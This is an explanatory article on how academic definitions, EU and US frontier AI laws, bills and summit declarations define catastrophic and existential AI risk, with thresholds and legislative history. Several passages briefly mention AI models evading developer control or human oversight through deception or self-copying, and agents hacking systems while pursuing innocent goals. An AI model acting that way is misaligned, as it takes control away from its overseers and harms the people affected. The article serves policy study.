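# How principles, statutes and codes define existential and catastrophic risk from AI

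## What the terms mean and which texts use them

Existential risk and catastrophic risk are names for the gravest harms that artificial intelligence might cause. Philosophers developed these terms in the 2000s to discuss threats to humanity as a whole, such as asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and machines more capable than people. Legislators later adopted parts of this vocabulary for laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A company that trains such a model must be able to tell from the law's wording which dangers it has to assess and what it has to report. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, and a bill is before the United States Congress. The definitions in these texts differ from one another in places, and from the philosophers' definitions nearly everywhere.

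### Existential, global catastrophic and catastrophic risk

Two definitions of existential risk are standard in academic work. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined it in 2013 as a risk that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the drastic and permanent destruction of that life's potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case under both definitions, but an event can qualify even if people survive it. Bostrom and Ord would also count a collapse of civilization with no possible recovery, or a regime that held the whole world in servitude permanently, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

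Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser term than existential risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, uses it for events that seriously damage human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. The editors put the lower limit somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths.

American frontier AI law usually uses the term "catastrophic risk", without "global", and sets a far lower threshold for it than for global catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier models, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property damage above $1 billion. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

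Harm large enough to fit one of these terms usually fits the terms for smaller harms too. Human extinction would also be a global catastrophe, and it would exceed the American threshold many millions of times over. A disaster that killed sixty people could meet that threshold and still be far too small to count as a global catastrophe. But the legal and philosophical terms also differ in the kind of harm they cover. If someone used a model to set up a permanent world dictatorship with few casualties and little property damage, that would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's wording, yet it would fall outside the American texts, which measure harm only in casualties and dollars.

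Other texts use different terms. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the European approach broader than any current US state law because it covers infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed both used "critical harm" as the defined term.

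### Accident and misuse

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help, such as by using its instructions to make a nerve agent. An accident is harm that no person intended, including harm from a model acting outside its developer's or user's control. They call for different precautions. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen its users and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but screening does little when the user is harmless and the model's own behavior causes the harm.

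The FRONTIER Act bill covers both misuse and accidents without distinguishing them by intention. Its definition includes help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, which will nearly always be misuse. It also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. That comes close to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, and it will usually be an accident. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives also covers conduct with no meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual committed it. This could be misuse, if a criminal deploys an AI agent for that purpose, or an accident, if an agent breaks into a computer system while pursuing an innocent goal its user gave it.

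Some politicians mix the categories in the same way. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, names catastrophic risk as his priority and includes under it both cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend.

### Binding and non-binding text

How much a definition matters depends on the kind of text it appears in. A principle is a statement of how developers or governments should act, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 AI companies signed voluntarily according to CSIS, are close to principles. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted and that courts and regulators enforce. A bill is a proposed statute. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is the European counterpart of a statute and applies directly in every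 member state.

A code of practice is harder to classify as voluntary or binding. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is voluntary, but companies have a reason to sign it. The AI Act allows a provider to rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties, while a provider that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. California's SB 53 also mixes the voluntary and the binding. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, its own written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses most of the wording, but the framework still has legal force. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

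Only some of the text in a binding law is itself binding. An operative provision creates a duty, power, right or penalty. A recital is a numbered paragraph at the start of an EU law that gives the legislators' reasons. Judges consult recitals when an article is unclear, but recitals impose no duties of their own. American bills sometimes open with findings, which serve much the same purpose.

The FRONTIER Act bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The definition alone doesn't require anyone to do anything, but later sections attach powers and duties to it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model on a written finding of such a risk. An independent verification organization (a licensed outside assessor) that came to the same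 conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of key terms, statutory definitions clarify what the legislature intended and give people rights or obligations. The review warns that courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as specialists do. The same problem would arise with "existential risk" in any text that leaves it undefined, because people ordinarily use "existential" for threats ranging from extinction to a company's poor quarterly results.

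### What a definition has to settle

A poor legal definition can cause problems for years. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Hardware improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

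A definition of catastrophic risk can miss its target in more ways than that, because it has more parts. Drafters must settle six matters before the words can shape anybody's duty. The FRONTIER Act bill has an answer to each of them, which makes it a convenient specimen:

- Size of harm, meaning how many casualties or how much damage is enough. The bill has the figures given above.
- Cause, meaning the route by which the harm must come about. The bill accepts weapons assistance, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and evasion of control. A harm that came about in any other way would not count, however many people it killed.
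- Models and uses covered. The bill applies to models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, and it exempts lawful activity of the federal government.
- Likelihood, including how closely the model must be tied to the harm. The bill's phrase is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to it.
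- Standard of care, the level of precaution against which someone judges the developer. Here the bill calls for mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.
- Consequence. Depending on its size, a developer would have to publish documents, report incidents and submit to audits, and in an emergency it might have to stop.

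Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold such as 10^26 refers to this total, and CSIS is wrong to describe it as a rate per second. Drafters use training compute as a rough proxy for capability because developers can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

The federal bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" specifies only the size, cause and likelihood of the harm, and part of the bill's coverage. The bill defines the compute figure and the standard of care separately, and sets out the consequences later. Two laws can therefore define the term almost identically and still impose different requirements. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define catastrophic risk much as the federal bill does, but they rely on the framework that each developer writes for itself, and Gluck observes that neither explicitly mandates specific tests.

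The shared entry also extends the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" in some ways and narrows it in others, a distinction that *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* draws between definitions. The entry covers an incident with as few as 51 serious injuries and no deaths, but it excludes, for instance, harm from information that was already public in a similar form.

### The texts and their status

The table gives the position on 2 December 2026.

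| Text | Issuing body | Date | Legal status | Defined term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024 | Binding regulation; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | July 2025 | Voluntary; a means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Systemic risk |
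| SB 1047 | California Legislature | Veto in September 2024 | Never became law | Critical harm |
| RAISE Act as first passed | New York Legislature | June 2025 | Amended version replaced it | Critical harm |
| SB 53 | California Legislature | Signature on 29 September 2025 | State law, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | New York Legislature and governor | Signature on 19 December 2025 | State law, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
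| SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Approval by June 2026 | State law | Catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | U.S. House of Representatives | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Bill in committee | Catastrophic risk |

The American texts trace back to SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency as a main tool. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, took a much lighter approach, and Newsom signed it. According to CSIS, the strictest state proposals failed, and the ones that became law stay close to what the industry already does. A July 2025 version of SB 53 added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text omits it.

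Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it, with chapter amendments that revise the text the legislature had adopted. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, and Gluck finds the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk identical. Commentary on the RAISE Act from the summer and autumn of 2025 therefore describes a definition that never took effect.

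Illinois followed in 2026. CSIS, whose comparison runs through June, lists SB 315 as recently approved and notes that it requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York do not. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages.

The Trump administration opposes much of this state legislation. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He is right on the basic point, because an executive order does not repeal a statute, but a court could strike down a state law or Congress could override it.

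The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt at the second. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The frontier safety part entered the House on 23 July with three sponsors from each party and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reports that in September Obernolte told an industry conference he hoped for a hearing in November, and said the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

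The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, and the bill's sponsors appear to have split since. Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By 2 December there were no reports of a hearing or a vote, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Rep.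 Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, would probably chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*.

The rewriting also affects the state definitions. The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targeted. Under the November summary, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The July text also wrongly cites "subsection (l)" of the definitions for the compute threshold. The definitions have no lettered subsections, and the twelfth numbered entry fits, so the letter is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

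## Texts that mention the risk without creating a duty

Many of the best-known texts on extinction or catastrophe from AI are unenforceable. They include lists of ethical principles, an open letter, a series of summit declarations and a one-page accord that Donald Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026. Few of them define the danger they name. One way to test such a mention is to check whether deleting it would change anyone's duties. If it wouldn't, the mention gives developers no instruction, though it may still matter by helping governments to agree or influencing a later law.

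### Early AI principles

Companies, governments and research groups published dozens of lists of AI principles in the second half of the 2010s. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 of them, with 13 from academic and non-profit bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy and safety, and used a language-processing technique to add words of similar meaning. A list counted as covering a topic if it contained any of those words. The topic closest to existential risk combined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of the 27 lists did not cover this topic.

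Zeng and colleagues had no keyword for extinction or catastrophe, so their result is only indirect evidence about existential risk. They also acknowledge that counting words has limits. "Race" means competition between countries in one list and ethnicity in another. Drafters treat "self-improvement" as a danger in AI systems but a virtue in researchers.

Hagendorff (2019) read 21 sets of AI guidelines for *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He found them by searching Google and several academic databases for texts from the previous five years, and chose those that covered the whole field and had proved relevant to international debate. He excluded most texts of purely national scope and most corporate policies, but kept the well-known lists from Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21, but none discussed existential threats or the danger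 of a malevolent AGI. He thought this might be because they were written mostly by computer scientists rather than philosophers, and added that "real" experts generally regarded strong AI as rather absurd. Four years later, however, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent computer scientists, signed a public warning about extinction.

The sample includes an exception to this finding, the Asilomar AI Principles. These are 23 short statements that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in 2017 after a conference in California. Under Principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Hagendorff did not count isolated mentions without explanation, which is presumably why he left this one out. But he waived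 that rule for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions, and his table lists Asilomar at 646 words, so by his own method it should probably have counted. The OpenAI Charter, at 441 words, is another doubtful case because its whole subject is AGI. It would therefore be fair to put the finding as "hardly any" rather than "none".

Without its five words on catastrophic or existential risks, Principle 21 would still call for effort in proportion to the expected impact of every risk. It also doesn't name anyone who has to make that effort.

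The word "commensurate" in the Asilomar principles gives very different results depending on who applies it. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its work will cause human extinction at one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and far more if the developer also counts future generations, so it might conclude that it should stop work. Another developer that considers the scenario absurd would put the expected impact at zero and might conclude that it need do nothing. Both could claim to follow the principles, and no one has the authority to tell either of them that it is wrong.

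### From the extinction statement to the summits

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. "Extinction" is a plainer term than "existential risk", and readers can understand it without knowing any philosophy. But the statement doesn't specify who should mitigate the risk, and "a global priority" could mean anything from a speech to a treaty.

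The 2023 statement names extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but it imposes no duty on any company or government comparable to those that international law imposes for the other two. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. A plaintiff might one day cite an executive's signature on the 2023 statement to show that the company knew its work was dangerous, but this would help little in a suit over any harm smaller than extinction.

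Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, noted that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met AI industry leaders to discuss existential risks, and that references to such risks were becoming more common in policy reports and white papers. Officials were adopting the term even though, Hobson found, researchers had until recently done little sustained work on what the field's two core concepts, risk and security, mean.

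Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. This covers both misuse and accidents, which is more than the 2023 statement specified. The governments did not define "catastrophic", and none of their commitments depended on the word. They agreed to identify shared risks, build up the science and develop their own policies, which they could do whether the worst harm was catastrophic or merely serious.

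Ministers came closer to a definition at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They described two kinds of "severe" risk: a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or copying itself without permission. These examples resemble the causes listed in the later American statutes. The ministers pledged to work on thresholds for severe risk but set none, so the examples had no consequence for any particular model. AI companies made separate commitments in Seoul, which matter mainly for the standard of care.

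The language of catastrophe then faded, and a binding international definition was further off in 2026 than in 2023. The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI. Its signatories commended the earlier summits' work and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no warning of their own about catastrophic harm. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. At the India summit a year later, the American delegation promoted AI exports and what it called real AI sovereignty, and its leader, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

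### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among several other executives who attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories committed their companies to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these commitments. The internal controls are for "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended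 ways.

The four commitments do not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". They mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but removing these examples would barely change what the companies promised. The companies would still have promised controls to ensure that their technology behaves as intended, and the words "areas like" already leave the list open. The commitments also set no level of harm at which a company must hold back a model.

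Even so, the accord has more practical content than the extinction statement. An outsider could find out whether Meta has set up an independent board committee or xAI has hired an auditor, but not whether either company has treated extinction as a global priority. The accord's weakness is that no court can enforce it if an outsider discovers a failure, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

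Press reports differ on whether the accord's second layer is mandatory. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the layer "mandates" internal teams and that companies "must" engage outside evaluators. The Hindustan Times reports that companies "should" have internal teams and "are expected to" engage outside evaluators. The Hindustan Times wording is closer to the accord's legal status, but a reader of the Yeni Şafak report could easily think that the United States had regulated frontier AI.

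Hagendorff worried about this kind of misunderstanding in 2019, when he argued that industry guidelines serve to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and that specific laws are unnecessary. The 2026 signatories, however, wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Some of the steps would be easy to codify, and Illinois already requires third-party evaluation. But legislators who wanted an auditor to check for catastrophic risk would have to define it themselves.

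On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Superintelligence now has an official usage that covers any AI, alongside its older meaning. If Zeng and colleagues repeated their keyword count on federal documents, they would count texts about ordinary AI, such as a memo on an office chatbot, as texts on superintelligence.

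### Rival meanings of existential catastrophe

When a text uses "existential risk" without defining it, readers can choose from several academic definitions. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) sorts these into four families, and the choice between them affects which events count.

The narrowest definitions equate existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves shows that this needs two changes. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. And if people evolved into a different species that flourished, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be a disaster. Her improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It still excludes permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom and Ord would count.

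The second family of definitions includes those cases by treating an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether a catastrophe has happened, because a dictatorship that seems permanent may fall in fifty years. Trivial acts can also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a world tyranny a century later.

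The third family replaces value with expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Greaves favors a version of this. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the future, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. The set p_C is p adjusted for what C would cause, and p_X is p adjusted for immediate, painless extinction. The fraction α is how much of the loss from extinction an event must match. The adjustments include only an event's effects. Greaves explains why with the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When the public finds out, its expectations collapse, but the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that began with the takeover.

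Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on α, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover and zero after extinction, and a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. If there is a 1 percent chance that people overthrow the regime and recover everything, the expected value after the takeover is about 6. That is a loss of 94 percent, which is an existential catastrophe on almost any reading. If the chance of overthrow is 30 percent, the expected value is 33.5 and the loss is 66.5 percent, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. Greaves regards both values of α as reasonable. She considers the vagueness desirable because the underlying concept is vague too.

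Bostrom's and Ord's definitions belong to the fourth family, which refers to humanity's lost potential. If "potential" is read literally as the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow would not count as an existential catastrophe, because that future remains possible. Greaves concludes that a sensible reading of "potential" leads back to a definition based on expected value.

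Philosophers can tolerate this vagueness because they mostly use the concept to decide which dangers deserve attention, and a borderline case does little harm. If a legislature attached a penalty to the undefined term, a developer would have to guess much more than α. It would not know whose probabilities count or whether it had to prevent a regime that spares everyone's life, and two competent lawyers could give it opposite advice on the same model.

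The definitions based on value also rely on moral views that many people reject. Greaves points out that the badness of extinction depends on disputed questions in population ethics, such as whether it matters that people who might have lived never do. Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further in *Democratising Risk*, arguing that the dominant approach measures existential risk by losses of value that only utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions can support, and that most people don't share those values. Their objection would be a serious problem for a law that adopted Ord's wording, but it has less force against the American statutes, which take no position on the worth of the far future.

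Ordinary usage gives a judge no clearer definition. *The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes surveys in which psychologists asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe short of extinction, and extinction. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was by far the greater one, because extinction forecloses the whole future. The paper reports that long-term consequences became the key consideration for most people when the question specified an extraordinarily long and good future, and concludes that laypeople's views on the badness of extinction may be relatively unstable. The surveys measured how bad people think extinction is, not what they take "existential risk" to mean. But if small changes in a question can shift people's judgment that much, a court would be unwise to assume that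 the public has a settled understanding of the term.

### The 2022 Act as a middle case

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of its annual defense legislation, is unusual among statutes in defining both global catastrophic risk and existential risk. It covers all kinds of hazard and does not regulate AI developers. According to the assessment that the research organization RAND carried out under the Act (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the statute defines global catastrophic risk as the risk from incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale" and existential risk as the risk of human extinction.

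Congress chose the narrowest of the four families. A permanent dictatorship would not be an existential risk under the Act, though it could well be a global catastrophic one. Even extinction can be interpreted in different ways, and the RAND report has a section on them. The Act also has a looser definition of the threats officials should consider, which includes consequences severe enough to cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". A long failure of one country's power grid might meet that definition without setting back civilization anywhere else.

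These definitions come with a duty. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of the risks, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, with expert estimates for the following three decades. Willis and colleagues assessed AI as one of six hazards, along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and impacts from asteroids or comets. The phrase "global catastrophic and existential risk" passes the deletion test, but only for officials, who would have nothing to assess if Congress deleted it from the Act. The Act requires nothing of AI companies, except perhaps that they answer questions.

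How precise a definition must be depends on its consequences for the people it covers, so the vague definitions in these texts do little harm. If an analyst reads "significantly harm" too broadly, the result is an extra chapter in a report. If a law used the same words to let an official halt a company's training run, it would invite a lawsuit the first time an official used that power.

### The case for vague wording

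Diplomats can reasonably leave a term undefined, because governments can agree on a word when they could not agree on its meaning. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, but probably would not have if it had contained a casualty threshold or a list of prohibited model capabilities. Governments at the summit also backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by Bengio, which gave later drafters a shared account of the evidence.

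Another argument for open wording is that it lasts longer. The Bletchley phrase is as usable in 2026 as it was in 2023, whereas officials would have had to revise any list of dangerous capabilities from that year. Vague language can also guide later interpretation, as the recitals of the EU AI Act do. This argument applies less well to the summits, because the recitals belong to a regulation with binding articles and the Bletchley Declaration has none. A Californian judge applying SB 53 would start from the definition in the statute and would have little reason to look at what 28 governments said at Bletchley.

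The record since 2023 gives limited support to the idea that governments agree on a vague phrase and then make it precise. The step from Bletchley to Seoul fits that pattern, but Paris doesn't, since the wording there was as accommodating as ever and two of the most important governments still declined to sign. The British government complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. Precise definitions came from state legislatures instead. The bill that became SB 1047 was before the California Senate within months of Bletchley and already included a damage figure. The Bletchley declaration may have made such bills more respectable, but Californian legislators had to define catastrophe themselves.

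### The objection that the phrase distracts

Some critics think these mentions do harm by drawing attention away from damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or welfare decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that studies how automated decisions affect people, is among those who object to talk of existential risk on these grounds. The objection applies especially to mentions that leave the risk undefined. An executive can appear responsible by signing a sentence about extinction, without making a promise that would cost money and that outsiders could check, such as a promise to stop using a biased screening tool.

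It is uncertain how much attention the phrase diverts from other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) finds that communication centered on existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and tend to underestimate exponential growth. If that is right, the phrase has probably not held the public's attention long enough to crowd out other concerns. However, politicians and civil servants are a smaller audience with limited time, and when they devote an international summit to catastrophic risk, they cannot use it to discuss welfare algorithms.

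Defined duties answer part of the objection. Once a statute specifies the harm and the developer's obligations, developers can't just sign a statement. They have to spend money on tests, incident reports and security that outsiders can examine. Much of that work addresses dangers well short of extinction. A developer that guards against its model breaking into computer networks, for example, protects hospitals and companies this year. Legislators can also address current harms and catastrophic risks in one law, as the EU did in the AI Act, which has rules on both AI in hiring and systemic risk.

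The other part of the objection still applies to the American frontier laws. Their thresholds exclude harm that reaches people one at a time, even when the total is very large. If a hiring system wrongly rejected a hundred thousand applicants, neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act would treat the result as catastrophic, because it would involve no deaths or property damage. Those applicants would need a different law, and a legislature that has just passed a frontier AI act may feel it has done enough about AI that year.

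## How much harm counts

American drafters measure harm in casualties and dollars, and their figures have changed several times since 2024. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Later drafters dropped that category, replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of people and doubled the damage figure to $1 billion.

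| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Harm must come from | Lost share value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | No single-incident rule; a series of cyberattacks could count | No rule |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule | No rule |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | No rule |
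| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Does not count |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Does not count |
| FRONTIER Act bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Does not count |

The RAISE Act as first passed set its threshold at 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, while SB 53 requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Damage of exactly $1 billion would therefore have met only New York's original test. Casualties and property damage are also tested separately, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither test.

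SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is lower than the 100 in New York's law before its amendments, so it covers more events. In a first comparison of the two states, written before those amendments, Gluck mistakenly called SB 53's threshold the higher one, although a lower threshold fits Gluck's conclusion that California defined the risk more broadly.

### California's change from 100 to 50

The casualty threshold in SB 53 was still 100 in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, gives the test as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The committee said the high threshold meant that "only the most dire situations" would fall under the bill.

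The figure was 50 by 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. It may have changed on 29 August, when LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a committee vote to pass the bill with amendments. The 5 September text also no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

The legislature's analysts don't seem to have explained why the casualty figure was lowered to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis in September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which lists thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The lower figure isn't on the list, as one would expect, because it widened the bill. The committee gives the figure without comment when it explains the definition, and no longer includes the July sentence about the most dire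 situations. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also mentions the figure only in passing. The sponsors may have accepted a stricter rule on combining harms in return for the lower count, but that is a guess.

### What counts as a casualty or as damage

All three September analyses shorten the casualty test to "more than 50 deaths". This is a serious error for anyone who relies on them, because the statute counts a serious injury the same as a death. For example, 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the test.

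Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill defines "serious injury". The battery provisions of California's Penal Code count a concussion or a broken bone as serious bodily injury. Federal criminal law often requires more, such as a substantial risk of death or the lasting loss of an organ's function. SB 53's clause on urgent incident reports uses the phrase "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" on its own includes psychological harm.

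The meaning of "serious injury" could decide whether an attack meets a threshold. In the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by the usual count and severely injured about 50. Thousands more went to hospital, most with milder symptoms. A similar attack carried out with an AI model's help would narrowly pass a threshold of 50 deaths and serious injuries. Whether it passed a threshold of 100 would depend on how many of the milder cases a court accepted as serious.

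American nuclear regulation defines the amount of harm more precisely. An accident can qualify as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" by killing or hospitalizing at least five people outside the site within 30 days, with clinical evidence of radiation injury. Hospital records can largely settle whether that has happened.

In measuring property damage, the U.S. House of Representatives bill counts both tangible and intangible property but excludes "the loss of value of equity", meaning falls in the value of company shares. SB 53 has the same exclusion, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Without it, a fall in share prices could make a modest incident count as a catastrophe under the law. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, although no property had been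 damaged, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

Much non-physical harm still counts. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If a frontier model had carried out that theft with no meaningful human oversight, the loss would have met the damage threshold without any injuries. A model that stole trade secrets worth more than $1 billion might meet it too, although the parties would probably spend years disputing their value.

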